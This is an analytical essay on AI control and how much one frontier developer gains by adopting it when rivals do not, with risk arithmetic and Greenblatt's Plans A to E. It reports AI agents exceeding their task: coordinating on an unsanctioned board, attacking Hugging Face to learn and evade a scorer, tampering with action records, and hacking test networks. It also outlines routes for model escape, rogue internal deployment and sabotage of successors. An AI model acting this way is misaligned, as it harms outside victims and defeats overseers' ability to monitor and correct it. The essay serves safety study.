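# The value of AI control when other frontier developers do not adopt it

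## What is AI control, and why does it matter who adopts it?

AI control is an approach to AI safety in which a developer assumes that its own model may be working against it, and sets up monitoring, permissions and security to prevent a catastrophe even if it is. Redwood Research, a small AI safety organization, did much to popularize the idea in the mid-2020s. Its advice is for frontier developers, the companies or state projects that build models at or near the highest capability of the day. Several of these developers compete, and one can adopt control while its rivals do not.

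### Two defenses against a scheming model

Developers train models on data and feedback rather than programming their goals directly, and they have no dependable way to determine what goals a trained model has. A model may therefore be misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its developer did not intend. The most troubling case is scheming, in which a model hides misaligned goals to gain power or avoid correction later. A scheming model has an incentive to behave well during tests, so good behavior in tests is weak evidence that a model is safe.

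*The case for ensuring that powerful AIs are controlled*, published by Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research in January 2024, describes two defenses against catastrophe from scheming AI models. Alignment means making a model's goals and behavior match what its developer intends, so that it does not scheme. Control means applying safety measures that prevent catastrophe even if the model is misaligned and tries to defeat them. If a developer uses both, a scheming model can cause a catastrophe only if both fail. Greenblatt and Shlegeris thought work on control would be much more tractable than work on alignment over the next eight years, largely because a developer can check control by finding out only what the model is able to do, while checking alignment requires finding out what goals the model has, which a schemer would misrepresent.

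The main outcome to prevent is escape, in which a model starts running, or copies its weights (the numbers that make it up), somewhere its developer does not monitor it and cannot stop it. A model might also run unmonitored on its developer's own computers, for its own ends, which is called a rogue internal deployment. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organization, Shlegeris called both very serious and gave a reason to fear rogue internal deployment more. The developer's data center might have room for 100,000 copies of the model, while an escaped model would start with no money and only the few machines it could rent or steal.

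### The model as a possibly compromised employee

The idea of AI control comes from corporate security. As Redwood Research put it, a company that is serious about security accepts that a few employees may be working for someone else and makes sure they cannot do much damage, rather than trying to prove that everyone is loyal. For an AI model, this means limiting its access, having a weaker but more trusted model review its actions, and having people investigate the most suspicious ones. Before relying on these measures, the developer has a team play the part of a scheming model and look for ways around them. The measures count as a success if the model would get caught, because clear proof of a plot would make a shutdown far more likely.

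Shlegeris told 80,000 Hours that having one copy of a model check another is much less reliable than having one employee check another. Probably fewer than 1% of Google's employees are spies, so an employee who checks a colleague's work is almost certainly honest, whereas copies of a single model are likely to be all scheming or all innocent. In other respects the developer is better placed than an employer. Spies can go home and talk to their handlers, but a developer controls almost everything a model sees. The developer can also stage the same temptation thousands of times and apply what it learns from one copy to the rest.

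### How far control reaches

Greenblatt and Shlegeris say that control will not work for "arbitrarily powerful AIs". It relies on humans and weaker models that the developer can trust, and they become less able to judge what the strongest model is doing as its lead over them grows. Redwood Research's argument depends on the order in which models pass three thresholds. Models become very dangerous when they could cause an existential catastrophe without countermeasures. They become transformatively useful when they could substantially reduce the risk from later models, perhaps by speeding up research thirtyfold. They become uncontrollable when no practical set of measures would contain them. Redwood is betting that models will be both dangerous and useful for some time before they become uncontrollable, and control is meant for that period.

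The philosopher Joe Carlsmith reaches a similar view in an essay on restricting what AI systems can do. He describes a "sweet spot" in which systems can radically improve humanity's competence but are too weak to overpower humanity, given its countermeasures. A superintelligent system could use strategies that no human would think of or recognize, and he argues that by the time such systems exist, developers will probably need a mature science of shaping their motivations.

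Control doesn't guarantee safety, even within the range where it is meant to work. If a developer's tests implied a less than 1% chance of catastrophe from a scheming model, Greenblatt and Shlegeris would estimate the actual risk at more like 5% to 20%, because the tests could be faulty.

The other limit is coverage. A developer establishes control for a particular model under particular safeguards, and those safeguards do nothing about a model that another company runs without them. Redwood Research's 2024 essay calls the danger from other actors exogenous risk. It offers a guess that one to three years would pass between a few leading developers having transformatively useful AI and others imposing large risks of their own. If those few all controlled their models, according to the essay, the delay "might be sufficient". This depends on every leader adopting control and on the followers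 being years behind.

### Why use a model nobody trusts?

Shlegeris expects that deciding whether to run a model suspected of scheming will seldom be simple. He told 80,000 Hours that he would be surprised if developers could get their estimate of the chance of scheming below 5% before AI does most AI research, and he doubts that a company would shelve its best model over a risk of that size. The company might have careless competitors with no plan to slow down, international coordination might have failed, or other models might already have escaped. Stopping alone has its own dangers in those conditions. Non-adoption by rivals is therefore part of the original argument for control, since developers would have less need to work with suspect models if all of them were careful.

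The positive reason for AI control is the useful work that possibly misaligned models can do under control measures. This controlled AI labor could go into alignment research, finding and fixing security flaws, or watching for rogue AI activity elsewhere. Greenblatt and Shlegeris add that it could be used to gain time, for example by helping governments enforce their rules or by designing better ways to track computing power.

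They also give a rough timetable. In their example, making all earlier human work obsolete would take a developer 30 years of research without AI help, controlled models speed research up thirtyfold, and setting up the control measures takes three months. The research then takes one year, and the whole effort takes 15 months. If the models were a hundred times faster still, the research would take a few days, but setup would still take three months. The figures are illustrative, not a forecast, but they give a sense of how long a lead an adopter might want, where a lead is the time by which one developer's capabilities are ahead of another's.

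### Careless leaders and careless equals

By January 2025 Shlegeris was planning for less favorable conditions. In *Ten people on the inside* (2025) he complained that much safety thinking assumed a responsible developer with a substantial lead, and he described several less cautious kinds of developer. The most cautious of these wants less than a 1% chance of its models escaping in the first year of deployment, and less than 5% even if the models try hard to escape. He thinks competition will probably prevent developers from meeting that standard. He ranks reasonable developers in a great rush next, followed by developers that are rushed, bad at safety measures and unwilling to spend much effort on them.

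He describes that last kind of company as one that occasionally talks about AI risk but does not take scheming seriously, though ten of its staff do. He imagines those ten with perhaps 3% of the company's computing power and permission to install any measures that inconvenience nobody else. Some readers found even this generous. One commenter on *Ten people on the inside* guessed 0.3% of the computing power, and thought that almost no useful measure leaves everyone's work undisturbed. On this picture, a non-adopter may well have a safety team and a public commitment to safety, but it lacks measures serious enough to work against a model that is trying to defeat them.

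Shlegeris saw two ways for such carelessness to matter:

- **Irresponsible leader.** One company is clearly ahead, and it is the careless one. He called this "pretty plausible".
- **Some irresponsible equals.** Many companies deploy powerful AI at the same time, and at least some of them are careless. He thought this very likely in any world with that many competitors.

If a careful developer trails an irresponsible leader, its safeguards cover only the weaker models, while the most capable models in the world run with hardly any. If the developers are evenly matched, the careful one has models as strong as any careless rival's and can put them to work under control, while the rival's models run without it. Shlegeris also drew different research priorities from the two cases.

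### The frontier in late 2026

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have the strongest public models, and they are close enough that their order keeps changing. The testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) combines many benchmarks into an Intelligence Index. In the version it launched on October 27, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 points, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 57 and Google's best model scored 50. Within weeks, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 60, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 then overtook it with 65 (PYMNTS, *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took second place in mid-November (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026).

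The three-point gap between first and second place depends on the effort setting. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that the top models tie at 62 when Fable 5.2 runs one notch below its maximum effort. Slightly earlier models were similarly close on a separate index from the research group Epoch AI. Lee reported in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on that index and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164, though Fable 5.1 led on software engineering.

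All these scores are for released models. Developers also have stronger models in-house, and control has to begin with those, since a model can attempt a rogue deployment before any customer has used it. OpenAI recently published figures on how well its successive models predict text, a rough measure of progress in the first stage of training. The figures show a large jump up to GPT-6.2 and a further gap to the next internal model, as Mowshowitz described in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. OpenAI's rivals have unreleased models too, so the actual gaps between the three developers could be larger or smaller than the public rankings suggest.

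Chinese developers are further back. According to Epoch AI's index, every frontier model since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. Many of the best Chinese models are open-weight, which means anyone can download, run and modify them. From the day of release, people can run such a model where its developer does not monitor it and cannot stop it, so the model would not have to escape to be outside its developer's control.

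Estimates of the open-weight lag vary with the method:

- The UK's AI Security Institute put leading Chinese open-weight models four to seven months behind in the middle of 2026, down from six to ten for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*.
- Epoch AI found an average lag of four months for open-weight models from any country in the early months of 2026.
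- Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted how long open-weight models took to match earlier frontier scores. On December 3 the best of them, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind.

The shortest of these figures may understate how far the followers lag. When Artificial Analysis rebuilt its index in October to rely mostly on private tests or held-out answers, the open-weight gap grew from 3 points to 12. One likely reason is that some models had scored well on the older tests because the questions were public. Epoch AI put GLM 5.3, one of the best Chinese open-weight models, six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. The same article estimates that the general Chinese lag could grow to nine months as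 the United States tightens access to chips and American developers make it harder to train on their models' outputs.

Of Shlegeris's two patterns, late 2026 looks more like the one in which developers are roughly level, at least among the American leaders, and a second group is within a year of them. No public evidence shows that any developer has the lead of one to three years that Greenblatt and Shlegeris hoped for in 2024. In 2025, Shlegeris spoke to 80,000 Hours of companies perhaps "within three months of each other". On the illustrative timetable, an adopter with a three-month lead would finish setting up its control measures at about the time a rival caught up, and would still have a year of research to do. By then, the rival's model could be as capable as the adopter's and under no control. This raises the question of how much one developer's measures help if the danger can come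 from another.

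## What could a misaligned model at a rival developer do?

A misaligned model at a rival could gain power in three ways. It could escape and sustain itself with outside computers and money. It could stay at its developer as a rogue internal deployment and influence the models that succeed it. Or it could do its job well and gain power as its developer gives it more responsibility. *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments*, the essay that introduced the term "rogue deployment", sorts possible catastrophes by whether they involve one. The distinction matters to a developer that has adopted control and is watching the rival from outside, because a model running in secret might get caught, while a model given power by its own developer breaks no rule that anyone could detect.

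### Escape to outside computers

An escaping model first has to get its weights out, or persuade someone to take them. It then needs machines with enough AI chips to run it, since ordinary laptops and phones can't run a frontier model. It has to rent these machines with money it earns or steals, or break into them, and then keep its access when the owners notice something odd. To become more than a nuisance, it must also use what the first copies earn to pay for more copies. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a benchmark called RepliBench to detect these replication abilities as they emerge.

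In *Rogue AGI Embodies Valuable Intellectual Property*, a 2021 post based on interviews with the researcher Carl Shulman, Mark Xu argues that an escaped model could become very rich. Xu imagines a company, Alpha, that spends a trillion dollars to create a model called Alice. If Alice escapes, Alpha still has between a hundred and a million times Alice's resources, and faster growth alone won't close that gap soon. Xu compares Alice to an employee who leaves a trillion-dollar hedge fund with $100 million, a ten-thousandth of the fund's capital. Even if the employee's capital doubled relative to the fund's every year, catching up would take about 13 years.

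But the employee also knows the fund's trading strategies, which could be worth closer to 10% of the fund than 0.01%. Alice is in a similar position, since its weights are the main thing Alpha has to sell. Suppose a competitor, Beta, wants to enter the market. Xu assumes that a monopoly on Alice is worth one to three times what Alice cost to train, that competition halves the available profits, and that Beta would win 10% to 50% of the market. He concludes that the weights are worth $50 billion to $1.5 trillion to Beta. The upper figure seems to leave out the halving, and including it would give $750 billion. Even $50 billion would buy a lot of computing power.

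Xu then extends the argument to the whole economy. If investors see that most output will eventually come from advanced AI, they will invest until training a powerful model returns perhaps three times its cost rather than 30 times. The market for models like Alice would then be worth a moderate fraction of the world's wealth, and the weights of any one of them would be worth a non-trivial fraction too.

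The biggest change since 2021 is how quickly weights stop being scarce. How much Beta will pay for Alice depends on how long it would otherwise have to wait. Raschka puts the best open-weight model about three months behind the frontier, so a thief would be selling a head start of some months, and the price should be far below Xu's. The price could rise again, since AISI cautioned that the short lag it measured on cyber tasks did not predict whether open-weight models would match the frontier's more recent jumps. Xu also mentioned a buyer in another jurisdiction, cut off from the technology by export controls, which is more plausible now that the United States is restricting Chinese developers' access to chips. A model that can steal money or computing power would not need to sell weights to get them.

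Outsiders have the best chance of noticing a misaligned model if it escapes. An escaped model has to use other people's machines, accounts and payment systems, so a cloud company, a bank or a victim may detect it before its own developer does. Another developer can also intervene, because the computers don't belong to its rival. That developer can warn the owners and help them find and fix the flaws the model is using. A copy running inconspicuously on a few rented machines would be much harder to find, and nobody could be sure of having found every copy.

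### A rogue deployment inside the developer

A model that stays on its developer's computers has to get computing power that nobody is tracking and keep the records that staff rely on looking normal, but it doesn't need money or a way to move its weights. Both tasks become easier as models write more of the developer's code and run more of its experiments, because people then review a smaller share of the work.

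A misaligned model's motive could be ordinary. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* discusses a May 2026 study of rogue deployments, conducted by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It attributes the motive to developers training models to be very aggressive about convincing people that they have solved a problem. METR found that agents "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks. Extra computing power helps with almost any task, so a model might take it without planning to seize control of the company.

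The larger danger is that a model with hidden access to training could alter the data or code so that its successor shares its aims or overlooks what the older model is doing. The developer would then use that successor to check later models. The 2024 essay *Catastrophic sabotage as a major threat model for human-level AI systems* describes this as a threat from models of roughly human-level ability, which were well beyond those available at the time.

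Outsiders would see almost no sign of what a misaligned model was doing. A data center draws much the same power whether its chips are doing authorized research or something else. The evidence is in internal logs, which outside reviewers see only if the company lets them. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared both redacted and unredacted drafts of its own assessment. A developer that doesn't take scheming seriously has less reason to write such an assessment, let alone share it. Other developers can't inspect that company's computers or switch them off. They can offer tools and warnings, or take their suspicions to a government, but they would probably have little evidence.

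### Promotion by the developer

The remaining route is for the model to be given more and more responsibility, which requires only good results and patience. This might appeal to a misaligned model because, in Xu's comparison, Alpha has at least a hundred times the resources of an escaped Alice, and a model that stays deployed can use some of them openly. A developer might first let the model write code, then choose experiments, then design the training of its successors and run the company's security. Customers and governments might then give it responsibilities too. At each stage, the people who could object would rely more on the model's advice about whether to object.

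Developers have begun to hand some of this work to AI models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. A misaligned model would therefore already have something to gain by waiting, though this is no evidence that the models doing the work are misaligned.

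To outsiders, the whole process would look like commercial success. A competitor might suspect trouble if it found worrying behavior in its own, similar models, and it could publish what it found. It could also try to win the rival's customers, which is harder if the rival has the better model. The misaligned model risks losing its chance if it waits, because its developer may replace it within months with a successor that has different aims. That gives it a reason to tamper with its successor's training, or to act early, when the attempt is more likely to fail visibly.

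### The Hugging Face incident

The closest thing to a real case began at OpenAI in July 2026, during a test of how well models could exploit known software flaws. Two METR researchers and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research later spent six days at the company reconstructing what its agents had done. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them used an unsanctioned message board to send more than 70,000 messages and files between July 8 and July 13. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model, and about 5% on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

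The hundreds of agents that attacked Hugging Face were apparently trying to pass a test. Some of the test's tasks were unintentionally impossible, and agents given those tasks looked for ways to make the automated scorer pass them anyway. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and less to steal answers. The agents expected the scorer to read the record of their actions and disqualify cheats, and they were looking for a way around this check, which OpenAI wasn't running.

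The agents' written reasoning showed that they recognized the attack as outside their task and unethical. Yet more than 90% of the 533 agents that had already been on the board for at least four hours took part. Some deliberately risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group.

The known harm was limited. According to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026), Hugging Face reported that the agents reached five customer datasets, internal credentials, one database, computing clusters and some code repositories. Hugging Face found no tampering with public models or datasets, though SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* notes that this finding rests on the company's own investigation. OpenAI acknowledged in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the agents also compromised parts of its research infrastructure. The agents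 got into systems belonging to other outside organizations as well.

Who noticed the attack is the most relevant question for a rival. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs. It erased an earlier message board on July 6, after an outage led to a security investigation, and restarted the tests the next day. OpenAI did not notice the attack itself while it went on for days, according to Reuters' sources cited in *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (Axios, 2026). Hugging Face, the victim, did notice. It locked the agents out on July 13 and disclosed the attack on July 16, according to Fortune (2026).

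By then most of the attack was over. Many agents, including all the main coordinators that METR identified, had stopped running at about the same time early on July 12. METR doesn't know why, but thinks an outside process probably killed them. This makes the case more like a rogue internal deployment than an escape. The agents depended on runs that OpenAI had started, so most of the attack ended with those runs, whereas a model running on its own machines would have kept going.

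The case is weak evidence about scheming. The agents were trying to get a passing score, and when they tampered with records of their own actions, the reasoning METR saw was about fooling the automated scorer, not people. METR did not examine how training had produced the behavior, whether the agents would have done something worse under other conditions, or how well OpenAI's safeguards worked. The compromise of OpenAI's own systems continued after July 13, and METR did not investigate that later activity either. OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally limit GPT-5.6 Sol's help with hacking, and METR thought those filters would probably have blocked many of the actions.

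One weakness of METR's evidence is that the investigators delegated most of the transcript reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, because the transcripts were so long. They caught the model making errors and could not rule out that it had misled them.

### Similar incidents elsewhere

Amodei says that incidents similar to the July attack, but less severe, have happened across the industry, including at his own company. He says every frontier developer should act as if the attack had happened to it. METR also mentions reports of improvised message boards in incidents involving other companies' agents.

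AISI, which evaluates models rather than developing them, also had an incident in which agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organizations during a routine cyber test. It later examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued an unsanctioned supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people install). In separate simulations, AISI found that GPT-6 Astra engaged in such attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models.

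These cases suggest that the behavior comes from something developers have in common, perhaps the way they all reward models for completing tasks. If so, a developer that adopts AI control should expect its rivals' models to misbehave in much the same ways as its own, but with fewer safeguards to stop them.

### What the newest models can break into

The models in the July attack are no longer the strongest. On December 1, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two newer OpenAI models had taken over AISI's hardest simulated company network without human help. Their task was to gain administrative control of the part that held the company's research. AISI had strengthened the network's security and had not planted any route into it. According to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded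 in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

The attacks were also cheap. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports a median of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. According to Enter.co's *Ciberataques con inteligencia artificial*, the fastest run took just over five hours and cost about $50.

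Several conditions made the task easier than a real attack:

- AISI had disabled the models' safeguards against hacking.
- The network had automated protection on its machines, but no person or AI was watching for intruders or responding to them.
- A setup error let the models reach internal systems from the start, though they had no login details.
- One standard protection for passwords was off, and the software lacked the most recent security updates.
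- The network was small and had no cloud services, which is unusual for a company today.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre thought the simulated network was probably more secure than many real ones, though it did not take the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organization. According to Enter.co, the Centre believes the newest models could possibly, perhaps probably, compromise some British company networks, in attacks that defenders could detect if they responded in time. The Centre also estimated that open-weight models are four to six months behind, so comparable ability could be openly available during 2027. A misaligned model at a careless developer would then be one of many possible attackers.

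The July attackers were weaker than the Astra models. OpenAI describes the internal model that led the attack as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed AISI's test. Scale is only a rough guide to skill, and hundreds of agents working together can do things that one cannot. Still, a swarm of Astra models would probably be considerably more dangerous.

### Could a swarm hold the internet?

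Amodei has made the most specific forecast of where this could lead. In September 2026 he worried that within 6 to 12 months (March to September 2027), a swarm as misaligned as July's but more capable could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers under one controller. He thought this could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He raised the worry as part of his argument for slowing the whole industry down, and he was describing what such a swarm could do, not predicting that one will appear.

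The trend in hacking ability gives it some support. In February, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models can complete with 80% reliability had been doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, it would grow by a factor of about 2.4 in six months and about six in a year. Newer models then beat the projection, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Models have also improved quickly on AISI's simulated networks. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish an earlier, weakly defended network, and by AISI's count it succeeded in only 3 of 10 attempts.

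Tests on real products have had less dramatic results. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* measured how well the model found unknown flaws in real software and hardware. It solved 39% of the challenges rated Hard, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the top category, Elite. A swarm trying to take over the entire internet would have to get past even the best-protected systems.

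Persistence is the weaker part of the forecast. AISI's test ended when the model gained control, and nobody tried to take control back, but a botnet has to survive attempts to remove it. In July, Hugging Face ended the agents' access within about two days of the first serious intrusion. Most hijacked computers also couldn't run a frontier model, so the swarm would still depend on data centers full of AI chips. If the model's developer owned those data centers, the developer could shut the swarm down as soon as someone there noticed it. An escaped model would have to keep control of scarce, expensive machines whose owners wanted them back.

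This evidence makes it plausible that a swarm could seize very large numbers of poorly defended machines by September 2027, and that alone could do extreme damage. Lasting control of the whole internet would require a further jump in ability and probably an escape.

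## How much of the total risk can one developer remove?

If a developer's control measures affect only its own models, they can remove no more than the risk those models create. The benefit depends on how much of the total risk comes from that developer, whether its rivals' models would be misaligned at the same time as its own, and whether the measures work as well as the developer's tests suggest. The worked examples compare these factors using illustrative probabilities, since nobody has measured the real ones.

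### A formula for total risk

Suppose that n frontier developers are at work over some period. Let pᵢ be the probability that a misaligned model from developer i causes a catastrophe in that time. For a developer of open-weight models, pᵢ has to include what its models do on other people's machines. If the risks are independent, learning that one developer had failed would not change the odds for the others. The world avoids a catastrophe only if every developer avoids one, so:

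Total risk = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

If one developer lowers its own risk and nothing else changes, the total risk falls by the size of that cut multiplied by the probability that no rival causes a catastrophe. The total therefore falls by almost the whole cut when the rivals are fairly safe, but by very little when they are almost certain to cause a catastrophe.

The formula treats all catastrophes as equally bad and leaves out dangers such as deliberate misuse. It also covers a single fixed period, so delaying a catastrophe until just after the period ends counts as complete success, and a shorter delay does not count at all.

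### Five equal developers

Suppose five developers each have an independent 4% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that none of them causes one is 0.96⁵, or 81.5%, so the total risk is 18.5%. If one developer adopts control and cuts its own risk by three quarters, to 1%, the total falls to 15.9%. That removes about 2.5 percentage points, or roughly a seventh of the total. Even perfect control at that developer would leave a total risk of 15.1%, because the other four would still have a 4% risk each.

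One developer can remove a smaller share of the total risk when there are more developers. With ten developers at 4% each, the total is 33.5%, and the same cut by one of them lowers it to 31.4%.

An adopter could reduce the total risk further if its controlled AI labor also made its rivals safer, perhaps by finding security flaws or producing research that they used. If this cut each rival's risk by a fifth, from 4% to 3.2%, the total in the five-developer example would fall from 15.9% to 13.1%. That 2.8-point drop is slightly larger than the one from the adopter's much larger cut to its own risk, because the smaller cut applies to four companies.

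The same arithmetic can work against the adopter. Control has costs, and adopting it could make rivals more dangerous, for example if they gained ground while the adopter slowed down. To find the break-even point, let q be each rival's new risk and set the probability of avoiding a catastrophe equal to what it was before adoption:

0.99 × (1 − q)⁴ = 0.96⁵

If adoption raised each rival's risk from 4% to about 4.7%, that would cancel the whole gain from the adopter making its own models four times safer. If only one rival's risk rose, it would have to reach about 6.9% to cancel the gain.

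No test could detect a change from 4% to 4.7% in a rival's risk, so a developer deciding whether to adopt control would have to judge, without measurements, whether its decision is likely to make rivals more careful or more reckless.

### One developer with most of the risk

Suppose a leader has a 12% chance of causing a catastrophe and four other developers have 2% each. The total is 18.8%, almost the same as with five equal developers. If the leader cuts its risk by three quarters, to 3%, the total falls to 10.5%, a 44% reduction. If one of the others made the same proportional cut, from 2% to 0.5%, the total would fall only to 17.6%.

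When the individual risks are small, the total is close to their sum, so the share of the total that an adopter removes is roughly its share of the sum multiplied by its proportional cut. The leader has 12 of the 20 points and cuts them by three quarters, which removes about 45% of the total. Each of the five equal developers has a fifth of the sum, so the same proportional cut by one of them removes about 15%.

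The leader's risk reduction is also harder to offset. The risk from each of the four rivals would have to rise from 2% to about 4.4% to cancel it out.

The leading developer could account for most of the risk because its models are the most capable, because it is careless, or both. In the pattern Shlegeris called an irresponsible leader, both are true. Control would then help most at the company that takes scheming least seriously, while a careful developer further behind could remove only about a percentage point of risk.

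The example with five equal developers is the more natural starting point, because the leading American developers of late 2026 are close in capability. It may still overstate how much risk one developer removes by adopting control, since developers with equally capable models need not be equally dangerous. A company willing to adopt serious control measures has probably already made its models safer in other ways, so it may start with less than an equal share of the risk.

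### When all the models are misaligned together

It is doubtful that the risks from different developers are independent, because frontier developers use similar training methods and the incidents of 2026 suggest that their models misbehave in similar ways. If one company's training method produces a schemer, its rivals' methods may well do the same.

Suppose misalignment is shared, with a 20% chance that all five developers' models are misaligned and an 80% chance that none are. If they are misaligned, each developer's models have a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, independently of the others. Each developer's overall risk is still 4% (20% of 20%), so the only difference from the earlier example is that alignment now succeeds or fails for all five developers at once.

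The total is then 0.2 × (1 − 0.8⁵), or 13.4%. This is lower than the 18.5% for independent risks because the catastrophes are more likely to happen together, and the total counts only whether at least one happens. If one developer adopts control and reduces its models' chance of success by three quarters, from 20% to 5%, the total falls only to 12.2%. That 1.2-point reduction is about half of what the same cut achieved when the risks were independent.

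Control prevents a catastrophe only if models are misaligned. In this example, that is also the only case in which the four rivals are dangerous. There is then a 59% chance that at least one of them causes a catastrophe, whatever the adopter does.

The total changes as follows when more of the five developers make the same cut:

| Number of adopters | Total if risks are independent | Total if misalignment is shared |
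|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18.5% | 13.4% |
| 1 | 15.9% | 12.2% |
| 2 | 13.3% | 10.8% |
| 3 | 10.6% | 9.0% |
| 4 | 7.8% | 7.0% |
| 5 | 4.9% | 4.5% |

Each new adopter removes more risk than the one before, and this effect is stronger when misalignment is shared. In the shared-misalignment column, the first adopter removes 1.2 points and the fifth removes 2.4. A developer that acts alone therefore removes the least risk. It may reasonably find control hardly worthwhile on its own and still want a rule requiring all five developers to adopt it.

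The contrast is much greater if uncontrolled models usually succeed in causing a catastrophe. Suppose there is still a 20% chance that all the models are misaligned, but each developer's misaligned models have an 80% chance of causing a catastrophe. Without control, the total risk is 19.99%. If one developer cuts its models' chance of success by three quarters, to 20%, the total is 19.97%. If all five do so, it is 13.4%. One developer's control removes almost none of the risk because a rival's misaligned models would almost certainly cause the catastrophe instead. More capable models could bring the real situation closer to this example, unless defenses outside the companies also improve.

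The benefit of helping rivals shrinks less than the benefit of the adopter controlling its own models. In the version where each developer's misaligned models have a 20% chance of success, using controlled AI labor to reduce that chance to 16% at each rival would lower the total risk from 12.2% to 10.5%. This 1.7-point reduction is in addition to the 1.2 points that the adopter gained by controlling its own models. The case for being the only developer to adopt control then depends more on how much the controlled models can help other developers.

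In practice, the risk of misalignment is probably partly correlated across developers. They use similar methods, but small differences in training could still produce a scheming model at one company and not at another.

### How sure can a developer be of its own reduction?

The examples assume that the adopter has cut its risk by three quarters. In practice, it would have to estimate the reduction from tests, and Redwood Research estimated in 2024 that the actual risk may be 5% to 20% when the measured risk is below 1%.

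Both figures assume that the model is scheming. Multiplying them by the chance that it schemes makes them comparable with the 4% and 1% in the examples. If that chance is 20%, a developer that takes its test at face value would put its overall risk below 0.2%. After Redwood's correction, the overall risk would be between 1% and 4%.

The 1% assumed for an adopter is thus at the favorable end of the range. At the unfavorable end, the adopter's risk stays at 4%, and the total with five independent developers stays at 18.5%. That end is probably too pessimistic, since a model with a 20% chance of defeating control measures would presumably have a higher chance of success without them. Still, the uncertainty about how well the adopter's measures work can be as large as the benefit it hopes for.

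The correction is so large because a good test must meet two difficult conditions. The people playing a scheming model must be at least as good at finding weaknesses as the model itself, and the developer must measure what the model can do even if it is deliberately underperforming. In 2024, Redwood thought developers could do both well enough for the first transformatively useful models. The human team has more time to think, knows more about the safeguards and can try again after a failure, whereas a model that fails may get caught.

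Some of these advantages may be shrinking. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that let developers monitor their models are weakening. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they expected. AISI's leaders had also written to the British prime minister on November 30, warning that researchers had no reliable evidence that existing safety measures could control more powerful systems (Inc. Russia, 2026).

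If developers copy one another's control measures and tests, they could also all miss the same flaw. If that flaw made the measures useless, the total risk with five adopters would be the same as with none, which is the top row of the table.

### Greenblatt's estimates for Plans A to E

The worked examples begin with invented probabilities for each developer. Another approach is to ask an expert how likely a catastrophe is overall, given how hard the world tries to prevent one. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, did this for AI takeover, in which misaligned models seize power from humans. He described five levels of political will, meaning how much governments and companies are prepared to do and give up for safety:

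- **Plan A:** Strong international cooperation provides about ten years for extensive safety work and a slow, controlled rise in AI capabilities.
- **Plan B:** The US government secures a lead of one to three years, which developers use for safety work.
- **Plan C:** The leading AI company has a lead of two to nine months and spends it on reducing misalignment risk.
- **Plan D:** A small team inside a company works on the problem with limited computing power and little support from the institution around it.
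- **Plan E:** Almost nobody makes a dedicated effort, so the priority is to increase political will.

His estimates of the risk of takeover run from about 7% under Plan A to 75% under Plan E. They rest on his judgment of how each situation would turn out, not on tests of particular safety measures. They show roughly how much an informed researcher thinks collective effort matters, but they don't isolate the effect of control, because the plans differ in several ways, including the time available, the resources for safety and the number of parties cooperating.

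In July 2026, the nonprofit AI Futures Project published a newer version of Plan A in *AI 2040*, a policy scenario that Greenblatt wrote with five others. In it, the United States and China agree to pace AI development together and pause for years once models reach the level of top human experts. The safety case for those models rests mainly on control, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Developers keep them in heavily guarded data centers, where models from other companies and countries monitor them and report anything suspicious to human reviewers.

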